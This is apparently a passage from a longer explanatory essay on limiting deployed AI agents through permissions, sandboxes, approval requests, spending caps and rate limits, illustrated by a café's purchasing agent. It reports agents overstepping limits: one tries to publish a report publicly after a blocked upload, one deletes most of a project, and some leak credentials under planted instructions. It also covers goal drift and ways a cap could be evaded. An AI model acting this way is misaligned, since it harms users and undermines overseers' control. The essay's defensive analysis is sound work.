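
Newer models did much better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They ran Gemini and Claude with and without extended reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure.

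But this stability depended on the history the model was given. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered. All the models continued the same run, so another transcript might give different results.

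In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 quarters pursuing low emissions as a temporary goal, and the models that took over from it were supposed to return to pursuing profits. They usually put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks it had already bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters. Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini stopped making this kind of error when the prompt specified that the goal also applied to existing holdings.

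In the café, this would matter when a new model takes over the ordering halfway through a budget. Changing models doesn't harm the budget if each model applies its own bias equally to present and future orders. But if the new model copies the old one's behavior, its bias depends on the record it is given, and tests that start with an empty record won't reveal that bias. The owner could give the new model only the facts it needs, such as stock levels and the remaining budget, without the old conversation. This would probably have worked in the simulation, where the newer models did well when they started from the beginning.

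An agent can also keep to a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 quarters and then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched. Stable preferences in the agent also create a bias if the principal's preferences have changed.

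Neither a budget nor a ranking rule would prevent this kind of drift. The fund had a fixed amount to invest, and the emphatic prompts told the agent to use all of it. The drifting agents kept to that amount but bought the wrong stocks, just as a purchasing agent could stay within its budget but start sending the largest orders to struggling branches. A list of permitted stocks would have restrained them more.

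Menon and colleagues measured ranking errors directly in a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue of an emergency room. The drift score was the proportion of pairs of patients in the wrong order, which also determines how well a ranking rule works. They report that the effect of an inherited transcript depended heavily on the environment. Agents were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to put the sickest first. A model that drifted here may have been following values its developers wanted it to have, so the score is hard to interpret as a loss of stability.

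### Measuring the variance of a bias

The formulas for linked limits require the variance of the bias between decisions, which none of these experiments estimates for an agent's real decisions. Hypothetical choices, such as whether a parrot is better than a coffee mug, have no right answer, so they can show that a model is inconsistent but not how far its actions are from what a principal would want. The trading simulation has a right answer, but it divides stocks into only two groups, and its drift scores mix the agent's bias with its mistakes.

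The café owner could measure the variance herself with past weeks for which she knows the right order. She would give the agent the same week's figures in several settings, such as with different instructions or after different conversation histories, and repeat each setting R times. If random errors have variance s², the variance of the average orders across settings will be about

τ² + s²/R.

Suppose τ and s are both 0.1, or $100. With one answer per setting, her estimate of τ² would be 0.02, twice the true value of 0.01. With twenty answers per setting, it would be 0.0105. To find out whether the agent favours particular branches, she would repeat the exercise with the same figures under different branch names.

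The result would apply only to the version she tested. None of the experiments described here includes a model released in the second half of 2026, and the results for earlier models are mixed. Larger models had more coherent preferences within one setting, and newer ones resisted pressure better. But of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. They also cite the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports that the model's preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how. So it isn't safe to assume that a more capable agent has a more constant bias.

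## Permissions and approval requests in deployed agents

The café owner could test her purchasing agent for weeks and still not know how the next version will behave. A permission list lets her limit what the agent does without having to predict its behavior. She might allow it to order from three approved suppliers, require it to ask before opening an account with a fourth, and bar it from changing her bank details.

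Such a list limits each decision separately, as the interval from $700 to $1,300 does, so preference drift weakens the list no more than the interval. But the list ignores earlier actions, so the agent could place ten permitted orders in one morning, and only a limit on total spending or order frequency would prevent that.

### How a permission works

A language model produces only text. To read a file or place an order, it writes a request in a set format, known as a tool call, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out. The harness can first check the request against a list of rules, then run it, refuse it or ask the user to approve it.

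Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules of six programming agents.

| Agent | Files inside the project | Files outside it | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allowed | Asks before reading, bars writing | On, with a fallback |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | None |
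| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Barred | Optional |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On, with a fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Barred | Optional |

The file rules cover only the harness's own tools for reading and writing. These agents can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and the harness can't reliably determine from a command's text which files it will change. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limit on any program the agent runs. If a command fails there, Codex and Cursor can request approval to rerun it outside the sandbox.

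Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with free network access could send out any private file it can read, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. A sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file tools or connections to outside services, which run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those too.

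A purchasing agent mostly uses accounts and websites, so its owner needs rules about the details of each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege (granting only the access a task requires) at several levels. The owner could hide the payroll system from the agent, let it use the payment tool only when an invoice is due, and restrict the payee and amount. She could also remove account numbers from what the model reads and give any second agent it calls no more access than its part of the job requires.

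An agent's permission to take an action can change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a refund, which a customer-service agent may issue while it has a valid delegation but not after someone revokes it. Access-control systems evaluate the policy separately from enforcing it, so an administrator can withdraw a permission without rebuilding the software that blocks the action.

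Refusing an action also doesn't determine what the agent will do instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A range of order sizes avoids this problem because it has no gaps, but tools and websites have no natural order, so any list of them has gaps. The person setting the limits is safer listing what the agent may do than what it may not, because her list then bars every action she didn't think of.

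### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would be easier. For example, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells the agent to prefer tools with the minimum permissions necessary for the task. Developers can also try to train the model to do this, as *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes. Unlike a rule outside the model, which limits what the agent can do, both methods only affect what it tends to do.

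Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the text the model could see, because the harness had condensed a long session to save space. A more obedient model would have done no better in those 28 cases. Because the reports cover only misuse, they can't show how often agents follow their instructions, but they do show that a written instruction isn't a firm limit.

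*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into automatic checks on tool calls. Its tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking and travel booking while some of the material it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. Without the checks, the attacks succeeded in 46.5% of banking cases with a Gemma model and 44.1% with a Llama model. With the checks, none of the banking attacks that the benchmark counts succeeded, though some planted payments still went to payees the user already had.

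In a travel task, the Llama model emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had given in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, and enforcement only makes a rule reliable if the owner has thought to include it.

### What enforced permissions cost

Enforced limits also block some legitimate work. Four experiments measured how much, with the same model under looser and tighter limits.

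Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 112 simple file tasks, first with its usual approval requests and then with YoloFS, an experimental file system that enforces rules about each file's location. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payees in AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SPA* (2026) and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) both tested information-flow control, which tracks data from untrusted sources and stops the agent from using it in sensitive actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement* also tested a less strict rule about where data came from, and a looser limit in which a language model chose a list of allowed tools for each task.

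| Experiment | Tighter limit | Task success, looser limit | Task success, tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Rules on file locations | 98% | 99% |
| *aiAuthZ* | Approved payees only | 100% | 80% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Rule on the origin of data | 84% | 63% |
| *SPA* | Information-flow control | 53% | 29% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Information-flow control | 84% | 33% |

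The location rules didn't reduce task success, and requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. But a program played the user and approved everything it could, so this result doesn't account for work that would be lost when a real user wrongly refused a request.

The fall from 100% to 80% came from one legitimate payment to a new payee, in a test of only 20 cases. The attacks failed against both models even without the list. In this test, the list therefore had a clear drawback and little measurable benefit, although it blocked several tool calls that served the attacker.

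Information-flow control lowers task success because agents often need untrusted data to do their jobs. To pay an invoice, for example, the purchasing agent has to take the amount from a document that someone else wrote. In the *SPA* experiment, this kind of check stopped about half of all attempts. The looser setting had let through at most 0.4% of attacks, and removing that small remaining risk lowered task success by 24 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for an agent that controls a bank account but not for one that drafts menus.

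### How people answer approval requests

Asking a person avoids having to settle every case in advance. How well this works depends on whether the person reads the request.

Anthropic has published the most data on how users respond to approval requests. Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are for safe actions. Users did reject 39% of Claude's longer plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, but people can dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous.

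A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. People may be more careful with their own files than these testers, who had nothing to lose in an artificial environment. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, the real refusal rate after many requests would have to be much higher than 5% for approval requests to be a dependable safeguard.

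People outside the software industry did better in a shorter test with plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.

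Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Part of this gap arises because people who chose "never" weren't asked about actions they would have refused, but that can't explain why the group with rules stopped fewer actions overall. Yan added some participants to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Still, it gives the owner little reason to expect that writing her own rules will make her more careful.

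### When asking pays

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the harm it would do, r the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is better than simply allowing the action when

p × H × r > c.

Malenko's headquarters audits only the large projects for a similar reason. In Yan's study, each decision took about eight seconds, which costs 7 cents if the owner's time is worth $30 an hour. The interruption costs her more than those eight seconds, so suppose each request costs $0.50 in total and a harmful order would cost her $500. If she catches 60% of harmful orders, asking for approval is worth the cost when at least one order in 600 is harmful. The threshold rises to one in 170 if she catches 17%, and to one in 50 if she catches 5%.

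She could also bar the action. This prevents all of the harm, but suppose it costs her $10 each time the order was legitimate, because she then has to place it herself. Compared with allowing the action, barring it gains

p × H − (1 − p) × $10.

Which of the three options is best depends on how likely the action is to be harmful and how attentive she is.

| Harmful orders she catches | Allow if the chance of harm is | Ask if it is | Bar if it is |
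|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | below 0.17% | 0.17% to 4.5% | above 4.5% |
| 17% | below 0.59% | 0.59% to 2.2% | above 2.2% |
| 5% | below 2.0% | never | above 2.0% |

As her attention falls, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks from both ends and disappears at 5%. A reviewer who approves almost everything adds a delay and very little protection, so she should sort her agent's actions into allowed and barred. The calculation overstates the value of approval requests because it assumes she never refuses a legitimate order. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

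The catch rate depends on how often the agent asks for approval. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session. Ten each have a 1% chance of causing $500 of damage, and the other 290 each have a 0.01% chance. If the agent asks only about the ten, the owner catches 17% of the harmful ones, which prevents $8.50 of expected damage at a cost of $5. If it asks about all 300 in no particular order, and her catch rate falls from 17% to 5% after the first 50 requests, she catches 7% on average. The requests then prevent about $4.50 of expected damage and cost $150. The 290 extra requests add $145 in cost and prevent less damage overall, because she misses more of the harmful actions.

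### Narrow limits and switched-off checks

Some developers conclude that narrow, enforced permissions are the only limit worth relying on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise that supports this view. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the action matched the user's wishes would not have helped, because the user gave the instructions. Keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them, or blocking the connection, would have prevented the leak every time.

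Even an enforced boundary can permit more than its author intended. Anthropic had allowed one of its agents to connect to the company's own servers because the product needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that the agent could use this connection to upload a user's files to a stranger's account. Anthropic now recommends treating approval of a website as permission to use every function on it. The café owner should therefore check what else her agent could buy from the approved supplier, such as gift cards.

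One argument against narrow limits is that people switch them off. *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns that users who meet repeated false refusals may disable a check or grant broader permissions than they need. Many users already seem to have done so. According to Anthropic's 2026 figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users have written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and many of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any program.

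In 80 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had turned on automatic approval. In another case, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that time and fatigue affect how closely people monitor an agent. These figures don't prove that strict limits caused all of this behavior, since some people who bypass the checks may be working in a container where an error does little damage.

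Users also loosen the limits as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step. That seems plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Stepping in also can't reverse a completed action that is irreversible, and Claude estimated that 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public interface are irreversible.

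Good evidence on both sides points to firm limits that rarely interfere with ordinary work. A sandbox can be such a limit. In Anthropic's internal use, it reduced approval requests by 84%, which would leave 48 of the 300 requests in the example. But a sandbox has to allow what the job requires. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fitted the work badly, for instance by blocking software tests. Repeated offers to rerun the failed commands outside the sandbox then encouraged users to turn it off.

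Software can also take over routine approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, simple rules allow the safest actions and a second model reviews the rest. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of critical systems with auto mode. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user, so this part of the system does count earlier actions.

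Adding a reviewing model doesn't remove the weakness of human approval if a person still decides the difficult cases. A third group in Yan's study used a model that flagged all seven overreaching actions, and the participants still approved 46% of them.

The remaining option is to reduce the harm a bad action does, rather than its likelihood. YoloFS holds all of an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command did. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. In the other three, it mistook the changes for normal behavior, but the user could still reject them at the end. The café owner could have her agent collect its orders in a draft basket, which she reviews once each evening. She would no longer be interrupted throughout the day, and she could still cancel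 any order during the review. She can't take back her bank details once the agent has disclosed them, so disclosing them belongs on the barred list.

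## Spending caps and rate limits in deployed agents

The café owner can stop an agent from placing ten permitted orders in one morning only with a limit that counts them. Payment companies now offer caps on what an agent may spend, and online services restrict how many requests it may send. These limits resemble budgets and quotas, but most set only a maximum, and many reset every hour or month.

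### How the limits work

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by software agents, in September 2025. The user signs a mandate, a digital document that sets out what the agent may pay for, and the companies that handle the payment check each purchase against it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a mandate can contain. For example, a user could name approved suppliers, set a maximum and an optional minimum for each payment, allow one payment a week for ten weeks, and cap the total at $10,000.

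She could also give the agent its own payment card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards with a limit on each purchase, a limit over a period, or both, such as $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. According to Stripe's *Spending controls*, the strictest limit applies when several overlap, although later tips and fees can still push the total over it. Meow's *Spend Controls for AI Agents* suggests $500 per purchase and $2,000 a month for an agent that manages software subscriptions. With those limits, the agent can make at most four $500 purchases a month.

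An agent also costs money whenever it uses a paid online service, such as a language model. The company that runs the service can put a gateway in front of it, which counts requests and refuses any above a limit. *API Cost Protection*, by nate, is a guide from Zuplo, which sells such gateways. It gives the example of 500 requests per user per hour and recommends adding a monthly limit. A hard cap refuses requests beyond the monthly limit, while a soft cap allows them and bills the user for the excess, so a soft cap doesn't restrain an agent.

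| Limit | What it restricts | What the agent still decides | Closest device in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for each payment | Size of each payment | How many payments to make | Interval |
| Cap on the total | Total spending, from above | How much of the total to use, and on what | Budget |
| Monthly card limit | Spending in each month, from above | The same, with a new allowance every month | Budget |
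| Request limit | Number of requests per hour | What each request is for and what it costs | Sequential quota |

### Spending caps and exact budgets

Frankel's budget removes a constant bias because the agent has to spend an exact total. AP2 also uses the word "budget", but its rule only requires the payments to total no more than the maximum, which makes it a spending cap in the theory's terms.

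A spending cap works much like an exact budget for an agent that orders too much. If the agent orders $200 too much at each of ten branches, it wants to spend $12,000 in an average week, so a $10,000 cap binds in about 99% of weeks. An agent that orders $200 too little at each branch wants to spend only $8,000. The cap almost never affects it, and the café is as badly supplied as under full discretion.

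| Agent's bias at every branch | Exact budget of $10,000 | Cap of $10,000 | Cap of $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$200 | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| None | 90% | 95% | almost 100% |
| −$200 | 90% | 52% | 52% |

These surplus shares also show an advantage of the cap over an exact budget. When most branches are quiet, an unbiased agent can spend less than the cap, whereas an exact budget would make it buy unneeded stock.

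A $10,000 cap stops even an unbiased agent from ordering the right amounts in half of all weeks, so an owner may want a looser one. A $12,000 cap stops the agent from doing so in only about 1.3% of weeks. But if the agent turns out to over-order by $200, the $12,000 cap has a surplus share of 65%, no better than a separate $1,300 cap on each order.

Unlike an exact budget, a spending cap doesn't guarantee that every agent with a constant bias will act as the owner would. It comes close only for agents that want to spend the whole amount. The optional minimum in an AP2 mandate doesn't restore the guarantee, because it applies to payments the agent makes and doesn't require the agent to make any. An owner who wants an exact budget has to enforce it before the payment stage, for example with ordering software that rejects the week's ten orders unless they add up to $10,000. Neither a cap nor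 an exact budget does anything about a favourite branch.

A sequential quota is easier to build from existing products. Extend's *Virtual card spend controls* describes a card that works for a single payment of an exact amount. An owner with one branch could give her agent ten of these cards, with amounts from $639 to $1,361, and tell it to use one each week. She would have to check that it did, since nothing stops it from using two cards in one week or leaving one unused. An order would also rarely total exactly $639, so the agent might have to buy supplier credit instead of specific goods.

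### Limits that reset

A rate limit of ten orders a week allows ten orders of $500 or ten of $1,500. An agent that wants to spend more can make every order a large one, because the limit doesn't make it save the larger amounts for busier weeks, as a sequential quota would. None of the theoretical guarantees for quotas applies to a rate limit like this.

Resetting a limit also changes its effect. Suppose the owner has one branch and replaces a ten-week budget of $10,000 with a cap of $1,000 that resets every week. The agent can no longer save money in a quiet week for a busy one. At a bias of 0.2, the surplus share is 32%, compared with 71% for the ten-week budget. The owner could increase the share to 65% by raising the weekly cap to $1,300, but since the agent places one order a week, this is the same as the best per-decision cap. The reset does help if the agent gives the present too much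 weight, because the agent can't spend money meant for later weeks.

If unspent money disappears at the end of the month, an agent that likes to spend has no reason to save any, but a cap doesn't force it to spend the remainder. Suppose the right amount for the café's last order is $900. If $1,800 is left, an exact budget makes the agent spend all of it, while under a cap, an agent with a bias of 0.2 spends $1,100. If only $400 is left, the order is $500 too small under either limit.

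### How much an agent can spend before anyone notices

Although a spending cap doesn't make the agent choose well, it does limit how much money it can waste. If an agent acts r times an hour, each action costs at most c, and T hours pass before someone notices a problem and stops it, the loss is at most

the smaller of r × c × T and K,

where K is the spending cap. If the cap resets, K has to be multiplied by the number of periods in which the agent was active before anyone stopped it.

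Suppose an agent can make one purchase an hour, with the limits Meow suggests of $500 per purchase and $2,000 per month. If it malfunctions on a Friday evening and the owner notices 60 hours later, the hourly and per-purchase limits alone would let it spend $30,000, but the monthly cap reduces this to $2,000. If the month ends that weekend, the agent could spend $2,000 before the cap resets and another $2,000 after.

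This limit holds whatever the agent wants and however often its preferences change. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* similarly argues that enforced limits bound the worst outcome even when an attacker has tricked the agent into buying the wrong things. However, the calculation covers only the money spent, and an agent that orders no milk can still cost the café a day's sales.

Even people who are watching an agent can be slow to detect a problem. Popov's *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* gives a hypothetical example from advertising. A brand gives its agent a $200,000 budget, and the agent switches to a new mix of television and retail advertising that costs $1,000 an hour. The first sales figures good enough to judge the change take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has committed $48,000, or 24% of the budget, without breaking any limit.

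The brand could lose at most $48,000, and it may lose less because the advertisements may work. If the new mix is worth 20% less than it cost, the brand has lost $9,600. Popov proposes a separate "risk budget", which caps spending under any one change that the brand hasn't yet assessed. With a risk budget of $12,000, the agent would have to stop after 12 hours and wait another 36 for the results.

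A smaller test is also less precise. If a quarter of the spending produces a quarter of the data, the margin of error roughly doubles, and the brand may not be able to tell whether the change helped. Popov adds that some goals take months to show results, so a two-day sales figure would be the wrong measure for them however much the brand spent.

### Reported overruns

The most widely repeated story of an agent overspending is probably fictional. In SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend*, a company's service reviews contracts for $1.58 each. On a Friday evening, an agent's request times out, and the agent keeps retrying until Monday morning. It processes each of a thousand contracts a thousand times, which costs about $1.6 million. Every request passes the gateway's checks, including its rate limits.

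The article names no company and gives no source for the bill, which is $1.58 × 1,000 × 1,000. Apidays' *Community Spotlight* calls the story an example shared by Derric Gilling. According to Sessionize's *Derric Gilling*, he manages a business that sells software for running such services and founded another that sells tools for analysing and charging for their use. Zuplo's guide then retells the story as an incident from early 2026. Without a named company or an independent report, the story should count as a worked example, not as evidence of how often agents overspend.

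The example is a weaker case against rate limits than it seems. A million requests in 60 hours is about 280 a minute, so the gateway must have allowed spending of roughly $440 a minute. Zuplo's example limit of 500 requests an hour would have kept the weekend's bill below $47,400. That is still a lot of wasted money, and a rate limit strict enough to prevent it would also slow legitimate work. A spending cap of $2,000 would have stopped the agent after 1,265 documents. SD Times also recommends tracking repeated requests, which would catch a retry loop before it reached the cap.

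A better-documented bill comes from a report in *The Register*, cited by nate, about a three-person company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, a thief stole the company's key and ran up $82,314 in 48 hours. At the thief's average rate, a hard cap of $360 would have stopped the spending within 13 minutes. The case shows the value of a cap, but it doesn't show an agent going wrong by itself.

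TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's warning that a badly configured agent could run up large costs without any attacker, and that existing security tools would probably miss it. The mechanism is plausible, but Forcepoint sells security products and the article describes no actual case. The argument for a cap therefore depends on the exposure calculation rather than on documented overruns.

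### Tests of agents with limited budgets

An agent may exceed its budget even when its instructions state the limit. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested this by telling models what each use of an outside tool cost and how much they could spend. Most used the tool less as the price rose, but they still systematically exceeded the budget. One Qwen model kept closest to it, while another Qwen model and Gemma often overspent even when each use cost more than $50. When the prompt left the budget implicit, every model failed to control its tool use. The models named in this comparison are all open-weight, so the leading commercial models may do better.

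Agents seem to manage a limit better when they can see how much is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) set limits of 10, 30 and 50 tool uses for agents that had to solve problems in conversation with a user. A tracker that showed the remaining allowance improved performance at every limit. In one comparison, agents with the tracker more often succeeded on every repeated attempt at a task, and used tools 5.4 times per task instead of 6.6.

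To spread a budget over time, an agent must also forecast what it will need later. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recorded each model doing a task without a budget limit, then replayed the recording to the same model one step at a time. At each step, the model had to predict a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible.

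The tasks included solving puzzles, researching on the web, repairing software and managing a warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. How well a model did a task was only weakly correlated (about 0.35) with how well it predicted the task's cost.

The warehouse task is the closest to the café. Over 24 simulated weeks, the models bought and allocated stock with limited money, time and storage space. The resources a model went on to use fell within its predicted range 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. For money, a straight-line projection from past spending was often as accurate as the model's own estimate, so the café owner could forecast spending herself in a spreadsheet.

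In the café, such optimism would have the same effect as favouring the present, even if the agent wanted the same things as the owner. If the agent underestimates each later week's needs by $100, the surplus share of a ten-week budget falls from 71% to 62%, and an underestimate of $200 lowers it to 37%. But Lin and colleagues measured forecasts of the cost of finishing a task, not of demand in future weeks, so the café agent's error could be quite different in size.

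### What tight limits cost

The most direct drawback of a tight limit is unfinished work. A hard cap can stop an agent just before it completes a task, so the owner pays for nearly all of the work and gets no result. Abandoning hopeless tasks early would save money, but in the *BAGEN* tests, models in runs that eventually failed still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

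Lin and colleagues also calculated the effect of stopping an agent as soon as it declared a task impossible. This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens (the units of text used for billing) in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because agents would have completed some of the abandoned tasks.

Suppose a run costs $1 and 40% of runs fail. Over 100 runs, stopping early saves $11 to $26 and loses 1.6 to 4.2 completed tasks. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile only if a completed task is worth less than a threshold between $3 and $16, depending on how these figures combine. The café's weekly order is worth far more than the computing it requires, so the owner should let the agent finish.

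Rate limits cause delay instead. At a steady 500 requests an hour, a legitimate job with 2,000 requests takes four hours, even if the service could handle it in minutes. The delay gives people time to notice a fault, but it affects every large job, most of which are not faults. These tests measured one task at a time, so they can't show whether agents rush to use up an allowance before it resets.

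### Keeping the cap out of the agent's reach

A spending cap does not limit an agent that can raise it, and an owner could easily give an agent this ability by accident. In an example from Stripe's documentation, a single request that includes the account's secret key changes a card's spending limit. An agent that could read this key could raise its own limit, so the owner should give the agent the card details and store the key where the agent can't read it.

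AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent attackers from planting instructions in what an agent reads. It therefore requires payment companies to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The user approves the limits on a separate, trusted screen, and the payment companies check them. The agent can propose any purchase, but it can't alter the signed mandate.

A cap on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment, because whoever checks a payment has to know about all the earlier ones. Suppose a mandate allows $1,000 in total and the agent sends an $800 order to each of two suppliers at the same moment. If a different company checks each payment and neither knows about the other payment, both orders go through. AP2 instructs agents not to approve overlapping purchases, and payment companies may reject them but don't have to. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present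 for the gate to verify* states that Farigate's software records AP2's limits on total spending and repeated payments but doesn't yet enforce them. Before relying on a total cap, the owner therefore needs to know who keeps the running total.

A spending cap also has to count spending that the agent moves elsewhere. Under Popov's risk budget, the agent can't start a new count by moving its spending to another channel or handing it to a second agent. If a gateway keeps a separate total for each session, an agent that can open new sessions can restart its count. Stripe lets the owner set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards, so an agent can't get around the limit by switching cards.

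Popov also warns against rewarding an agent for reaching its cap. A company that earns a percentage of what its agent spends loses income whenever the agent pauses, so it shouldn't set or enforce the cap.

The simplest safeguard is a separate bank account with a small balance. Kiplinger recommends this on the advice of Aaron Painter, the head of the identity-verification company Nametag. Painter warns that if a customer authorises an agent and it buys the wrong thing, banks treat the purchase as the customer's responsibility. With a separate account, the most she can lose is roughly its balance, provided the agent can't transfer more money into it.

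### Limits set by the platforms

Suppliers and other online platforms also limit agents, mainly to protect themselves. A wholesaler might restrict an agent to 60 requests an hour to keep its website running, or bar agents altogether so that customers see its advertisements.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a middle way called Certified Delegation. A user could authorise an agent to do anything she may already do in her own account. The platform could exclude the agent for failing verifiable conditions, but not just for being automated. These conditions include respecting rate limits, keeping records for audits, collecting no more data than necessary and stopping when the user withdraws permission.

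Zhang and Xu argue that if platforms can exclude agents at will, users and developers have less reason to spend time and money on making agents work well there, since the platform could later shut them out or demand a share of the benefit. They also argue that if users have an unconditional right to bring agents, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and its other customers. In their simulations, certification wastes less value than either extreme, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model and don't present them as estimates for any real platform.

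*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) supports a similar right by comparing an agent to a web browser. A platform shouldn't care which browser a customer uses, and an agent working for her isn't a separate customer who would otherwise have paid for access. The comparison is less convincing for an agent that checks prices every second, which no person with a browser would do. A rate limit can restrict such frequent checks without barring agents that behave more like ordinary customers.

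It therefore matters who chooses the rate limit. A platform free to set its own could effectively exclude agents, without formally refusing them, by allowing too few requests for any agent to be useful. A certified agent could also stay within the supplier's rate limit and still order twice as much milk as the café needs, so the owner would still have to set her own cap.
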